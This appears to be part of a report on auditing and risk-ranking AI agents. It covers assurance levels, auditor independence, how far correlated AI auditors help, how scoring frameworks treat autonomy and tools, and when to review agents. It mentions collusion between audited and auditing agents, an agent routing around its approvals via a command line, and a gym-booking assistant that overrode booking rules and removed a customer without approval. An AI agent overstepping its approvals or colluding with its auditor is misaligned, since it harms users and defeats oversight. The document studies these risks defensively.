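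| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | Firmer conclusions about the whole company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Does the same, deeply enough to detect serious deception | Can rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The October review of Anthropic's report is closest to AAL-1, since the reviewers had only the company's own account. The six staff inside Anthropic look like a step towards AAL-2. Neither arrangement could rule out deception, because a company could hide a system by not showing it to them.

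METR's reviews are also narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues propose, which together would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. METR's reviews of misalignment mostly concern unintended behaviour, so a company could get a good opinion from METR and still have poor protection against the theft of customers' data.

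Under the proposal, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient reviewer. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR, and would benefit from more auditing. That is a reason to scrutinise the recommendation to expand the auditing industry, but less of a reason to doubt the distinction between the levels, which mostly describes what an auditor has seen.

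### Grading the auditor's independence

An auditor can have excellent access and still depend on the company in other ways. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence from 0 to 3 in three parts: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the audited agent, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
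|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs that the agent can't edit but its operator or provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, supplier and set of tools | Signed records with an outside witness, so later changes show |
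| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI model, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from protected hardware, so the provider can't fabricate them in the first place |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved good opinion has to compromise only one of the three parts. An audit earns a 3 for control if a regulator appoints the auditor, but it still gets a 0 overall if the auditor runs the same model as the agent and reads only the agent's description of its own work.

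If a supplier won't disclose which model its product uses, the shared-technology grade can't be higher than 1. This rule could affect many audits, because Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. An auditing agent therefore has a good chance of running on the same family as the agent it checks.

METR could get at most a 2 for control, because no third party appoints it or guarantees its access. Its evidence would probably get a 1 wherever it relied on ordinary company records. Deep access therefore moves METR's work up the AAL scale but does little to raise its independence grade, so a reader needs both scales.

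### Why ten AI auditors may count as two

A company might hope to make up for shared technology by using more AI auditors. The formula for effective reviewers shows how little this may help. Suppose each of n auditors misses a given fault with probability p, and r is the correlation between the misses of any two of them. The variance of their average is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For k fully independent auditors, the variance would be p(1 − p)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of auditors:

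k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten auditors and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| AI auditors | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand auditors are worth less than two independent ones.

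The formula measures how much information the panel's average verdict contains. It doesn't give the chance that at least one auditor catches a fault, which is often what a company wants to know. If each of two auditors misses 10% of faults independently, both miss 1% of them. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 5.5% (0.10² + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90). The second auditor then catches 45% of the faults the first one missed, compared with 90% if the two were independent.

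How much a larger panel helps depends on why the auditors' misses are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that some faults fool every auditor built on the same technology, in which case extra auditors soon stop helping. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that the misses might be correlated only because some faults are harder to spot than others. Both explanations can fit the same data on pairs of auditors. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of about 0.44, all nine members of a panel would miss a fault 4.6% of the time under the first explanation and 0.9% under the second. Researchers would have to test panels of at least three auditors to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

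The 0.44 comes from a study, cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes. Putting these numbers into the formula gives (9/2 − 1) / 8, or about 0.44. This result suggests that a mix of suppliers helps less than one might expect. But the judges were scoring AI-written text, not auditing agents, and Ghanem and Al-Bander didn't re-examine how the study arrived at two votes. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for audits of agents.

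### Calculated detection rates

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how well different audits would work on an agent that matches invoices to orders and deliveries. They consider four faults that the agent itself has missed or caused: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with a different payee, a log that an operator rewrites afterwards, and secret cooperation between the audited agent and an auditing agent. The table gives the chance that each audit finds and reports the fault it is worst at detecting.

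| Audit | Control, technology, evidence | Overall grade | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team with an agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, the provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, separate technology, records from protected hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
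| External firm, different supplier's model, tamper-evident records | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| External firm, separate technology, records from protected hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

These percentages come from assumptions, not from observed audits. For the first row, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the auditing agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent. It then catches only 9.9% of what the first agent missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, so the audit surfaces 5.9% of the first two faults (0.6 × 9.9%). With other reasonable values, the figure runs from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% under a more cautious assumption about separate technology. The model also leaves out checks that people make themselves, so even the range is a poor estimate for an internal audit team that does its own testing. It does not penalize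 false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would look perfect.

The two zeros are more reliable than the other figures, because if an operator can rewrite a log without leaving a trace, an auditor who has only that log can't detect the change, however independent or clever the auditor is.

The results also show that a higher overall grade doesn't always mean a better worst case. The internal team with separate technology gets a 1 and the external firm with a different supplier's model gets a 2, yet the internal team does slightly better in the worst case. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades with every opinion. A company that can make only one improvement may do better to change the auditor's technology or secure its logs than to hire an outside firm that runs the same model, though this too depends on the assumed numbers.

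### An AI auditor at work

Anthropic's search for incidents in its own test records gives some evidence about how reliable AI auditors are. Its July review relied on a search by AI agents and found three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while compiling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident. The incident, the earliest of the four, dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

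The relevant transcripts weren't in the set, so adding auditors or making them more independent wouldn't have uncovered it. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat this kind of gap separately from independence. They want auditors to state, for every important record, which population it came from, whether they finished reading it, and what they left out and why. Here an outside reviewer's request seems to have helped before the reviewer had read anything, because it made the company's staff go back to the records.

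Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged ones. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

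Finding four out of four is encouraging but limited evidence that the search works. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would catch all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. Because Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models, the review would get a 0 or a 1 for shared technology. The same applies to a section of Anthropic's August report in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from its models. Claude may well have noticed real mistakes, but its review shouldn't count as an outside opinion.

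A random check of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan passed over wouldn't settle the matter either. If people read 3,000 of them and found nothing, up to 0.1% of the full set, or about 470,000 transcripts, could still contain an incident. A better test would be for someone outside the team to hide a few hundred realistic made-up incidents among the transcripts, including some without an obvious web address, and count how many the search finds.

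## Deciding which agents and which access to review first

Few companies could give every agent the scrutiny that METR gave Anthropic's. Suppose a company has 300 agents and enough staff to review 40 of them thoroughly each year. It has to choose those 40 using information that is easy to collect, mainly its agent inventory, because it doesn't have the staff to run tests and check logs for all 300. Several frameworks turn such information into a score or a category. They differ on what to score and how to combine the parts, so the choice of framework can change which agent comes first.

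### Scoring each action in its context

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score single actions rather than whole agents, and the score depends on the circumstances. Submitting a form on an unfamiliar website, for instance, should score higher than submitting the same form on the company's own site. A language model lists the relevant circumstances (contexts) and the dimensions of risk, such as privacy and reversibility. It then rates each context on each dimension from 0 to 1. People can correct the ratings and change the weights. The raw score, gamma, is

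γ = Σ u × (Σ p × s)

where s is the rating of one context on one dimension, p is the weight of that context within the dimension, and u is the weight of the dimension. The inner sum runs over contexts and the outer sum over dimensions. Dividing gamma by the total of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100. With the sample settings, the software approves actions that score below 30, applies a safeguard between 30 and 60, and passes higher scores to a person.

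In the paper's one example, a web agent is about to create an account on an untrusted site for a user whose identity it hasn't verified. The action scores 58, and its highest ratings are for consent (0.80) and autonomy (0.72). The agent therefore pauses, asks which email address to use and verifies the user. The example illustrates the method but doesn't validate it, because Satta Chiris and Mishra don't compare the scores with experts' judgements or with harm that agents caused.

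Because the score is an average, several good ratings can hide one very bad one. For example, suppose an agent is about to delete the only copy of an archive. The model rates the deletion 1.0 on reversibility and 0.1 on consent, autonomy, privacy and knock-on effects. With equal weights and a single context, the score is 100 × (1.0 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 28, so the software approves the deletion.

AURA has a second measure that would catch this. It multiplies the standard deviation of the ratings by 200 to show how unevenly the risk is spread, and the deletion gets 72 out of a possible 100. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review when the average is low and the spread is high, but their sample cut-offs use only the average. Their example weighting gives 50% to core dimensions such as transparency and fairness, 40% to the sector's rules and 10% to risks specific to the action. If irreversibility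 belongs to the last group, the worst possible rating for it adds only 10 points.

An auditor who wants to rank agents with AURA could score every action in the inventory and rank each agent by its worst one.

### Scoring a whole agent

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, give each agent a single score. They write for banks, which already keep inventories of their statistical models and sort them by importance. Their Degree of Autonomy score is

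R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

| Part | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| I, impact (1 to 10) | Only retrieves information | Writes directly to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation |
| A, autonomy (1 to 5) | A person approves every action | Nobody reviews individual actions |
| T, tools (0 to 20) | No tools | Any set of tools whose weights add up to 20 or more |

A tool adds 0.5 to the tool score T if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an outside service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. R can be at most 38. An agent with an R of at least 28.5 belongs in Tier 1, which gets the most thorough checks, and one with an R below 15.2 belongs in Tier 3. For example, an agent that executes trades without human review has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5, and a T of 13, so its R is 0.6 × (10 × 5) + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2, which puts it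 in Tier 1.

The cap on T stops a long list of harmless tools from inflating the score. One of the paper's 17 invented agents indexes logs and documents with 60 read-only tools. Adding its tool weights directly to I × A would give a score of 32, but the actual formula gives 9.2, which keeps the agent in Tier 3.

The breadth of an agent's tools can raise its tier if the agent is near a boundary. Seven of the 17 agents would drop a tier if their tool scores were zero. The abstract is wrong that tool breadth can never raise an agent's tier. The paper's proof shows only that tools can't lift an agent out of Tier 3 when its impact and autonomy are very low.

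The formula also gives a lot of credit for human approval. If a person approves every action, A is 1, and even an agent with the highest impact and the maximum tool score gets only 6 + 8 = 14. That keeps it in Tier 3, where the only required check before deployment is on the distribution of its outputs. An agent with the highest impact rating and one tool, which makes wire transfers, would score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.0 if a person approved each transfer, less than the log indexer's 9.2. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, fewer than one in seven refused an obviously dangerous command, so approval is too weak a safeguard to justify ranking the wire-transfer agent below the log indexer.

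Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework in a simulation. When they made the trading agent fail its checks, their software blocked the six agents that relied on its output directly or through other agents. This shows that the blocking rule works as designed, but not whether agents with high scores do more harm. R doesn't count how many other agents depend on the one being scored, so an auditor could reasonably move an agent up the list if its mistakes would spread to six others.

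### One scale or two

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, sorts agents into four categories, called scopes. It illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings.

| Scope | Agency and autonomy | What the meeting agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Finds free times, and the user books the meeting |
| 2 | Limited | Suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user approves |
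| 3 | High | Books the best time itself after the user asks for a meeting |
| 4 | Full | Reads in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet, and books a time without a request |

Like Feng and colleagues, AWS separates agency (what an agent may do) from autonomy. But both rise together from scope to scope in the matrix, so an agent with a lot of one and little of the other has no obvious place. In a later post, AWS describes the matrix as a way to match controls to a system's "autonomy level", as if agency and autonomy were a single scale.

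In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog, Huang (2025) criticises this approach using the example of an agent that watches millions of payments a day for fraud. The agent can't block a payment or change an account, which suggests Scope 1, but it starts its own investigations around the clock, which suggests Scope 4. Huang also objects to labelling read-only agents "no agency", because they still decide which data to look at and how to combine it.

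Huang proposes a grid with two scales instead. An agent gets 1 point if it can only read, 2 if it can only write and 3 if it can do both. It also gets 1 to 3 points for autonomy, and the risk score is the product of the two. Separating the scales is a clear improvement, but the scores don't fit Huang's own view that the fraud monitor's read-only access makes it "inherently lower risk despite high autonomy". The monitor gets 1 × 3 = 3, while a write-only agent that needs approval for everything gets 2 × 1 = 2.

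The score may be more accurate than the text here. Someone who hijacked the monitor could learn about many customers' finances, and OpenAI points out that an organisation can't always undo a disclosure, even though reading changes nothing in the system. Whether an agent has write access is therefore a poor substitute for a rating of how much damage it could do.

### Adding or multiplying

The rule for combining two ratings can decide which agent comes first. Here, both scales run from 1 to 5.

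| Agent | Autonomy | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that can only read | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Payment agent that needs approval | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Adding puts the monitor first, and multiplying puts the payment agent first.

Multiplying the ratings is well justified if they are proportional to real quantities. If an autonomy rating of 4 meant that a loss was twice as likely as at a rating of 2, and an impact rating of 4 meant that the loss was twice as large as at a rating of 2, the product would rank agents by expected loss.

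Adding the autonomy and impact scores can also rank the two agents by expected loss, if each step on the autonomy scale multiplies the probability of harm by the same factor as each step on the impact scale multiplies the loss. Suppose that factor is ten. The monitor is three steps higher than the payment agent on autonomy, so harm is 1,000 times as likely, and two steps lower on impact, so the loss is a hundredth of the size. Its expected loss is therefore ten times the payment agent's, and its sum is one step higher, so the sums rank the two correctly.

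That assumption about autonomy is hard to believe, because it makes harm 10,000 times as likely at level 5 as at level 1. If each added level of autonomy only doubles the probability of harm, the monitor is 8 times as likely to do harm as the payment agent, but the payment agent's losses are still 100 times as large. Its expected loss is therefore 12.5 times the monitor's.

Multiplying the two ratings also fits the intuition that autonomy matters more when an agent can do more damage. Letting an agent work unsupervised adds a lot of risk if it can empty a bank account and hardly any if it can only look up the weather. Adding the ratings would raise the score by one point per step of autonomy in both cases. Multiplication is therefore the better default, although a company that can estimate probabilities and losses, even roughly, should use those instead.

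The ratings may matter more than the choice of rule. If the monitor reads customers' payment records and its impact should be rated 2 instead of 1, its sum is 7 and its product is 10, so it comes first under both rules. An auditor should probably spend more time checking the impact rating than choosing between the rules.

### The invoice agent before and after the command line

The invoice agent from the inventory example works alone but needs approval for payments above €500 and for email to new addresses. A reasonable rating is 4 for autonomy and 3 for impact. On Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's impact scale, which is twice as long, the same agent gets a 6. The scores for its six tools add up to 14.5: 0.5 each for reading the mailbox and looking up suppliers, 1 for web search, 2.5 for editing supplier records, and 5 each for sending email and making payments.

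The company then gives it a command line on the server that holds the database password and the bank key.

| Version of the agent | Autonomy | Impact | Sum | Product | Degree of Autonomy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 20.2 (Tier 2) |
| Command line added, old ratings kept | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 22.2 (Tier 2) |
| Command line added, new ratings | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 31.8 (Tier 1) |
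| Command line in a sandbox with no keys or network | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 21.2 (Tier 2) |

The second row shows the scores after the command line is added to the list of tools. The command line counts as one irreversible tool, so it adds 5 to T and only 2 points to R. The sum and the product don't change because they don't use the list.

The third row accounts for how the command line affects the rest of the inventory. The agent can now get around its approvals, so autonomy rises to 5. Only the bank's own limit still restricts its payments, so impact rises to 4. The second and third rows differ only because a person reconsidered the ratings. A company that recalculates scores automatically whenever the list of tools changes would miss the difference.

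The invoice agent ranks first of the three agents under both rules, before and after the change, so the auditor wouldn't notice the change from its rank. A yearly ranking wouldn't reveal it either if the company added the command line the week after the ranking.

### A minimum review for severe actions

An agent that can do something severe and irreversible should be reviewed whatever its total score. For example, the wire-transfer agent whose transfers need human approval scores 8.0, which combines the worst possible impact with an autonomy rating that is reassuring only if approvers pay attention. If they don't, the loss is as large as it would be without an approval step.

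Averages can also mislead auditors when they grade test results. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) give an example from published tests of how often an older model, GPT-4-0314, revealed an email address from earlier in its prompt. The model never did so when simply asked, but it did so 51% of the time after one example of a model disclosing such information and 84% of the time after three. On their severity scale of 0 to 5, these results rate 1, 4 and 5. The mean is 3.3, but they grade the model as a 5 because an average would hide that its protection fails with little prompting. They add that a single leak in a regulated setting may deserve a high severity rating, whatever the leak rate.

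The same reasoning supports a fixed minimum review for agents. OpenAI advises companies to prioritize by what an agent can affect, which actions it can complete without another decision, and how hard the effects are to reverse. A minimum review should also cover severe actions that do need approval, since an approval step can fail. The reviewer would look up the agent's credentials in the system that issued them, then attempt the severe action with dummy data to confirm that the limit stops it. They would also find the attempt in the logs and check that somebody can stop the agent and restore what it changed. This might take a day, while a full review could take weeks.

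The minimum has to be selective, because a rule that flags half of a company's agents doesn't save much work. AgentRiskBOM's rule for priority review flagged 7 of 13. A company can flag fewer agents by defining "severe" by an amount or a named system, such as payments above €10,000 or any deletion in the customer database.

### What official guidance asks for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and match safeguards to the result. It gives no formula for combining the three. Australia led the writing of the guidance, working with the US agencies NSA and CISA and the cybersecurity authorities of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026).

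The guidance is firmer about approval and requires a person to approve high-impact actions before the agent carries them out. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions count as high-impact. The guidance gives system resets, sending data out over the network and deleting critical records as examples. It also says that requests to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed them. These examples would make a good first draft of a company's list of severe actions.

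For actions with moderate stakes, the guidance suggests approval by several agents. This is a weaker safeguard if the agents run on the same model, since they may all miss the same fault. The guidance also tells reviewers to prioritize cases in which a safeguard stopped the agent or a person refused its request. This evidence takes little effort to collect and can't be found in an inventory, and a company could use it to move agents up the list between reviews.

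The authorities also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would have few agents that rank high for review, but many companies already let agents handle payments and customer records.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, bases the risk of an agent's actions on factors such as their scope, whether they are reversible and how autonomous the agent is. It treats action space and autonomy separately, as Huang does. IMDA first published the framework in January 2026. The current version, revised in May, adds the complexity of the system and the use of other companies' products as risk factors.

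IMDA also wants people to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and organisations to audit whether that oversight still works. It suggests monitoring override rates and response times, which an auditor could also use to correct the autonomy rating. If the payment agent's approver accepts everything unread, the agent's autonomy is closer to 5 than to 2.

Both documents name reversibility, but the Degree of Autonomy score gives it little weight. If a tool's changes are irreversible rather than reversible, T rises by 2.5, which adds only 1 point out of 38 to R unless someone also raises the impact rating.

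Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists autonomy and access to tools among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. Those criteria are for classifying models, so they don't help a company decide which of its own agents to review first. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that the major regulations were written before AI was deployed as agents.

### When to review an agent again

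A ranking goes out of date when the agents change. The joint guidance describes a company that lets an agent handle purchasing and checks its permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's broad access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

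Four kinds of change should prompt a new review, and each calls for different checks.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New tool | What it can do together with the existing tools, and which inventory entries it makes unreliable |
| Wider credentials | The worst single action the agent can now complete, according to the system that issued the credentials |
| Removed approval | What approvers used to reject or correct, and whether anything else would stop it |
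| Stronger model | Every limit that held only because the old model didn't find a way around it |

An update can add a tool that no one at the company chose. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may gain a write function in its next version, and advises companies to block the new function until its owner has reviewed it.

Switching to a stronger model is the easiest change to overlook. OpenAI's checklist calls for reassessment when an agent gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments, but it doesn't list a new model. The joint guidance includes model changes among the conditions to test. AISI's incident is a good reason to include them, since its agents' internet access had stayed the same while the models improved.

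Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj have the strictest rule for rechecking agents. Their system checks for a new version of the underlying model every hour for Tier 1 agents, every day for Tier 2 and every week for Tier 3. When it finds one, it suspends the agent until the agent passes its checks again, with no exceptions in Tiers 1 and 2. A change to the agent's standing instructions also triggers new checks.

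This rule is safe but could be very disruptive. If a supplier replaces the model behind all 300 of a company's agents on the same day, the rule stops all of them. A more practical plan would be to keep the old version running where the supplier allows it, rerun automated tests on every agent, and then move agents to the new model in order of rank, with a person reviewing the highest-ranked ones first. Where the supplier doesn't allow this, the company could suspend only the agents on its list for minimum review.

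Companies can also let unusual behaviour trigger a review, but they have to set the threshold carefully. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj monitor whether an agent's stated reasoning drifts from earlier examples. In their simulation, a common way of setting the threshold flagged about 90% of the Tier 1 agents that were behaving normally, which is so many false alarms that reviewers would soon ignore them. A corrected threshold flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten normal ones, though the alterations were large and therefore easy to detect.

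Small changes can also add up without any one of them seeming important enough for a review, so each agent should have a deadline for its next review even if nothing appears to have changed.

### The top of the list and a random sample

A company that reviews only its highest-ranked agents won't discover which risky agents it ranked too low. For example, a rater would probably have given the PocketOS coding agent a low impact rating, because they wouldn't have known it could access a powerful token.

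Even an agent that seems trivial can take actions its user didn't expect. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that a user in Australia asked to book gym classes. It changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The harm was small, but few risk frameworks would have ranked a gym-booking assistant high enough for review.

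The company with 300 agents could use 30 of its 40 yearly reviews on the agents at the top of the list and the other 10 on agents chosen at random from the remaining 270. The table shows the approximate chance that the random reviews find at least one agent with a serious fault, assuming that a review never misses one.

| Share of the other agents with a serious fault | 10 random reviews | 30 random reviews |
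|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |

Ten random reviews will probably show if the ranking is badly wrong, but they can't show that the remaining agents are safe. If all ten are clean, as many as 26% of the others could still have a serious fault. Three years of clean results would lower that to about 10%, but only if the agents hadn't changed much, which is unlikely.

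The right split between random reviews and reviews from the top of the ranking depends on how much the company trusts the ranking. Each random review replaces one from the top of the list, where faults should be more common. That trade is worthwhile when the ranking is new and nobody knows whether it is right. A company might start by choosing half of its reviews at random and reduce the share as results come in.

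Random reviews also discourage people from understating the risk of their own agents. In Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, the business unit that owns an agent proposes its impact rating, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it. The unit has a reason to propose a low rating, but less reason if a reviewer might examine the agent anyway.

Auditors can sample only the agents on the company's list, so they should use part of their budget to search for unlisted agents that employees built themselves.

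### Are the scores too precise?

These scores imply more precision than they have. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj report a score of 29.00 for an agent that prepares capital reports, which puts it in Tier 1 by half a point. If a rater gave it 3 for autonomy instead of 4, it would score 23 and drop to Tier 2. Changing one rating by one point is enough to move 8 of the 17 agents to a different tier. Errors of that size seem likely, since Cihon and colleagues' three raters agreed poorly about agents' actions even on a three-level scale.

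The usual reply is that a score only needs to sort cases, and the same 17 agents support this. Ten of them are in the top two tiers. Even if a rater got one rating wrong by one point for every agent, in whichever direction distorted the ranking most, all ten would still score higher than the other seven, so an auditor would know to examine the same ten first. But the agents are invented, with a wide gap between the two groups. In a real company, agents might be spread evenly along the scale, and the auditor would have to treat those near the cut-off as ties.

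The reply works for random errors in the ratings, but not for a formula that consistently misjudges one kind of agent. The wire-transfer agent's ratings were already correct, and the formula still placed it below a log indexer. A minimum review covers the cases somebody has thought of, and random sampling gives some chance of finding the rest.

Random sampling also lets a company test its own ranking. Suppose reviewers find serious faults in 12 of the 30 top-ranked agents. If they find serious faults in only 1 of the 10 random agents, the ranking is probably helping, though ten reviews are too few to be sure. If they find them in 4 of the 10, the rate is 40% in both groups. The company could have found about as many faulty agents by choosing all 40 at random, and it should change the ratings or the formula before the next round.
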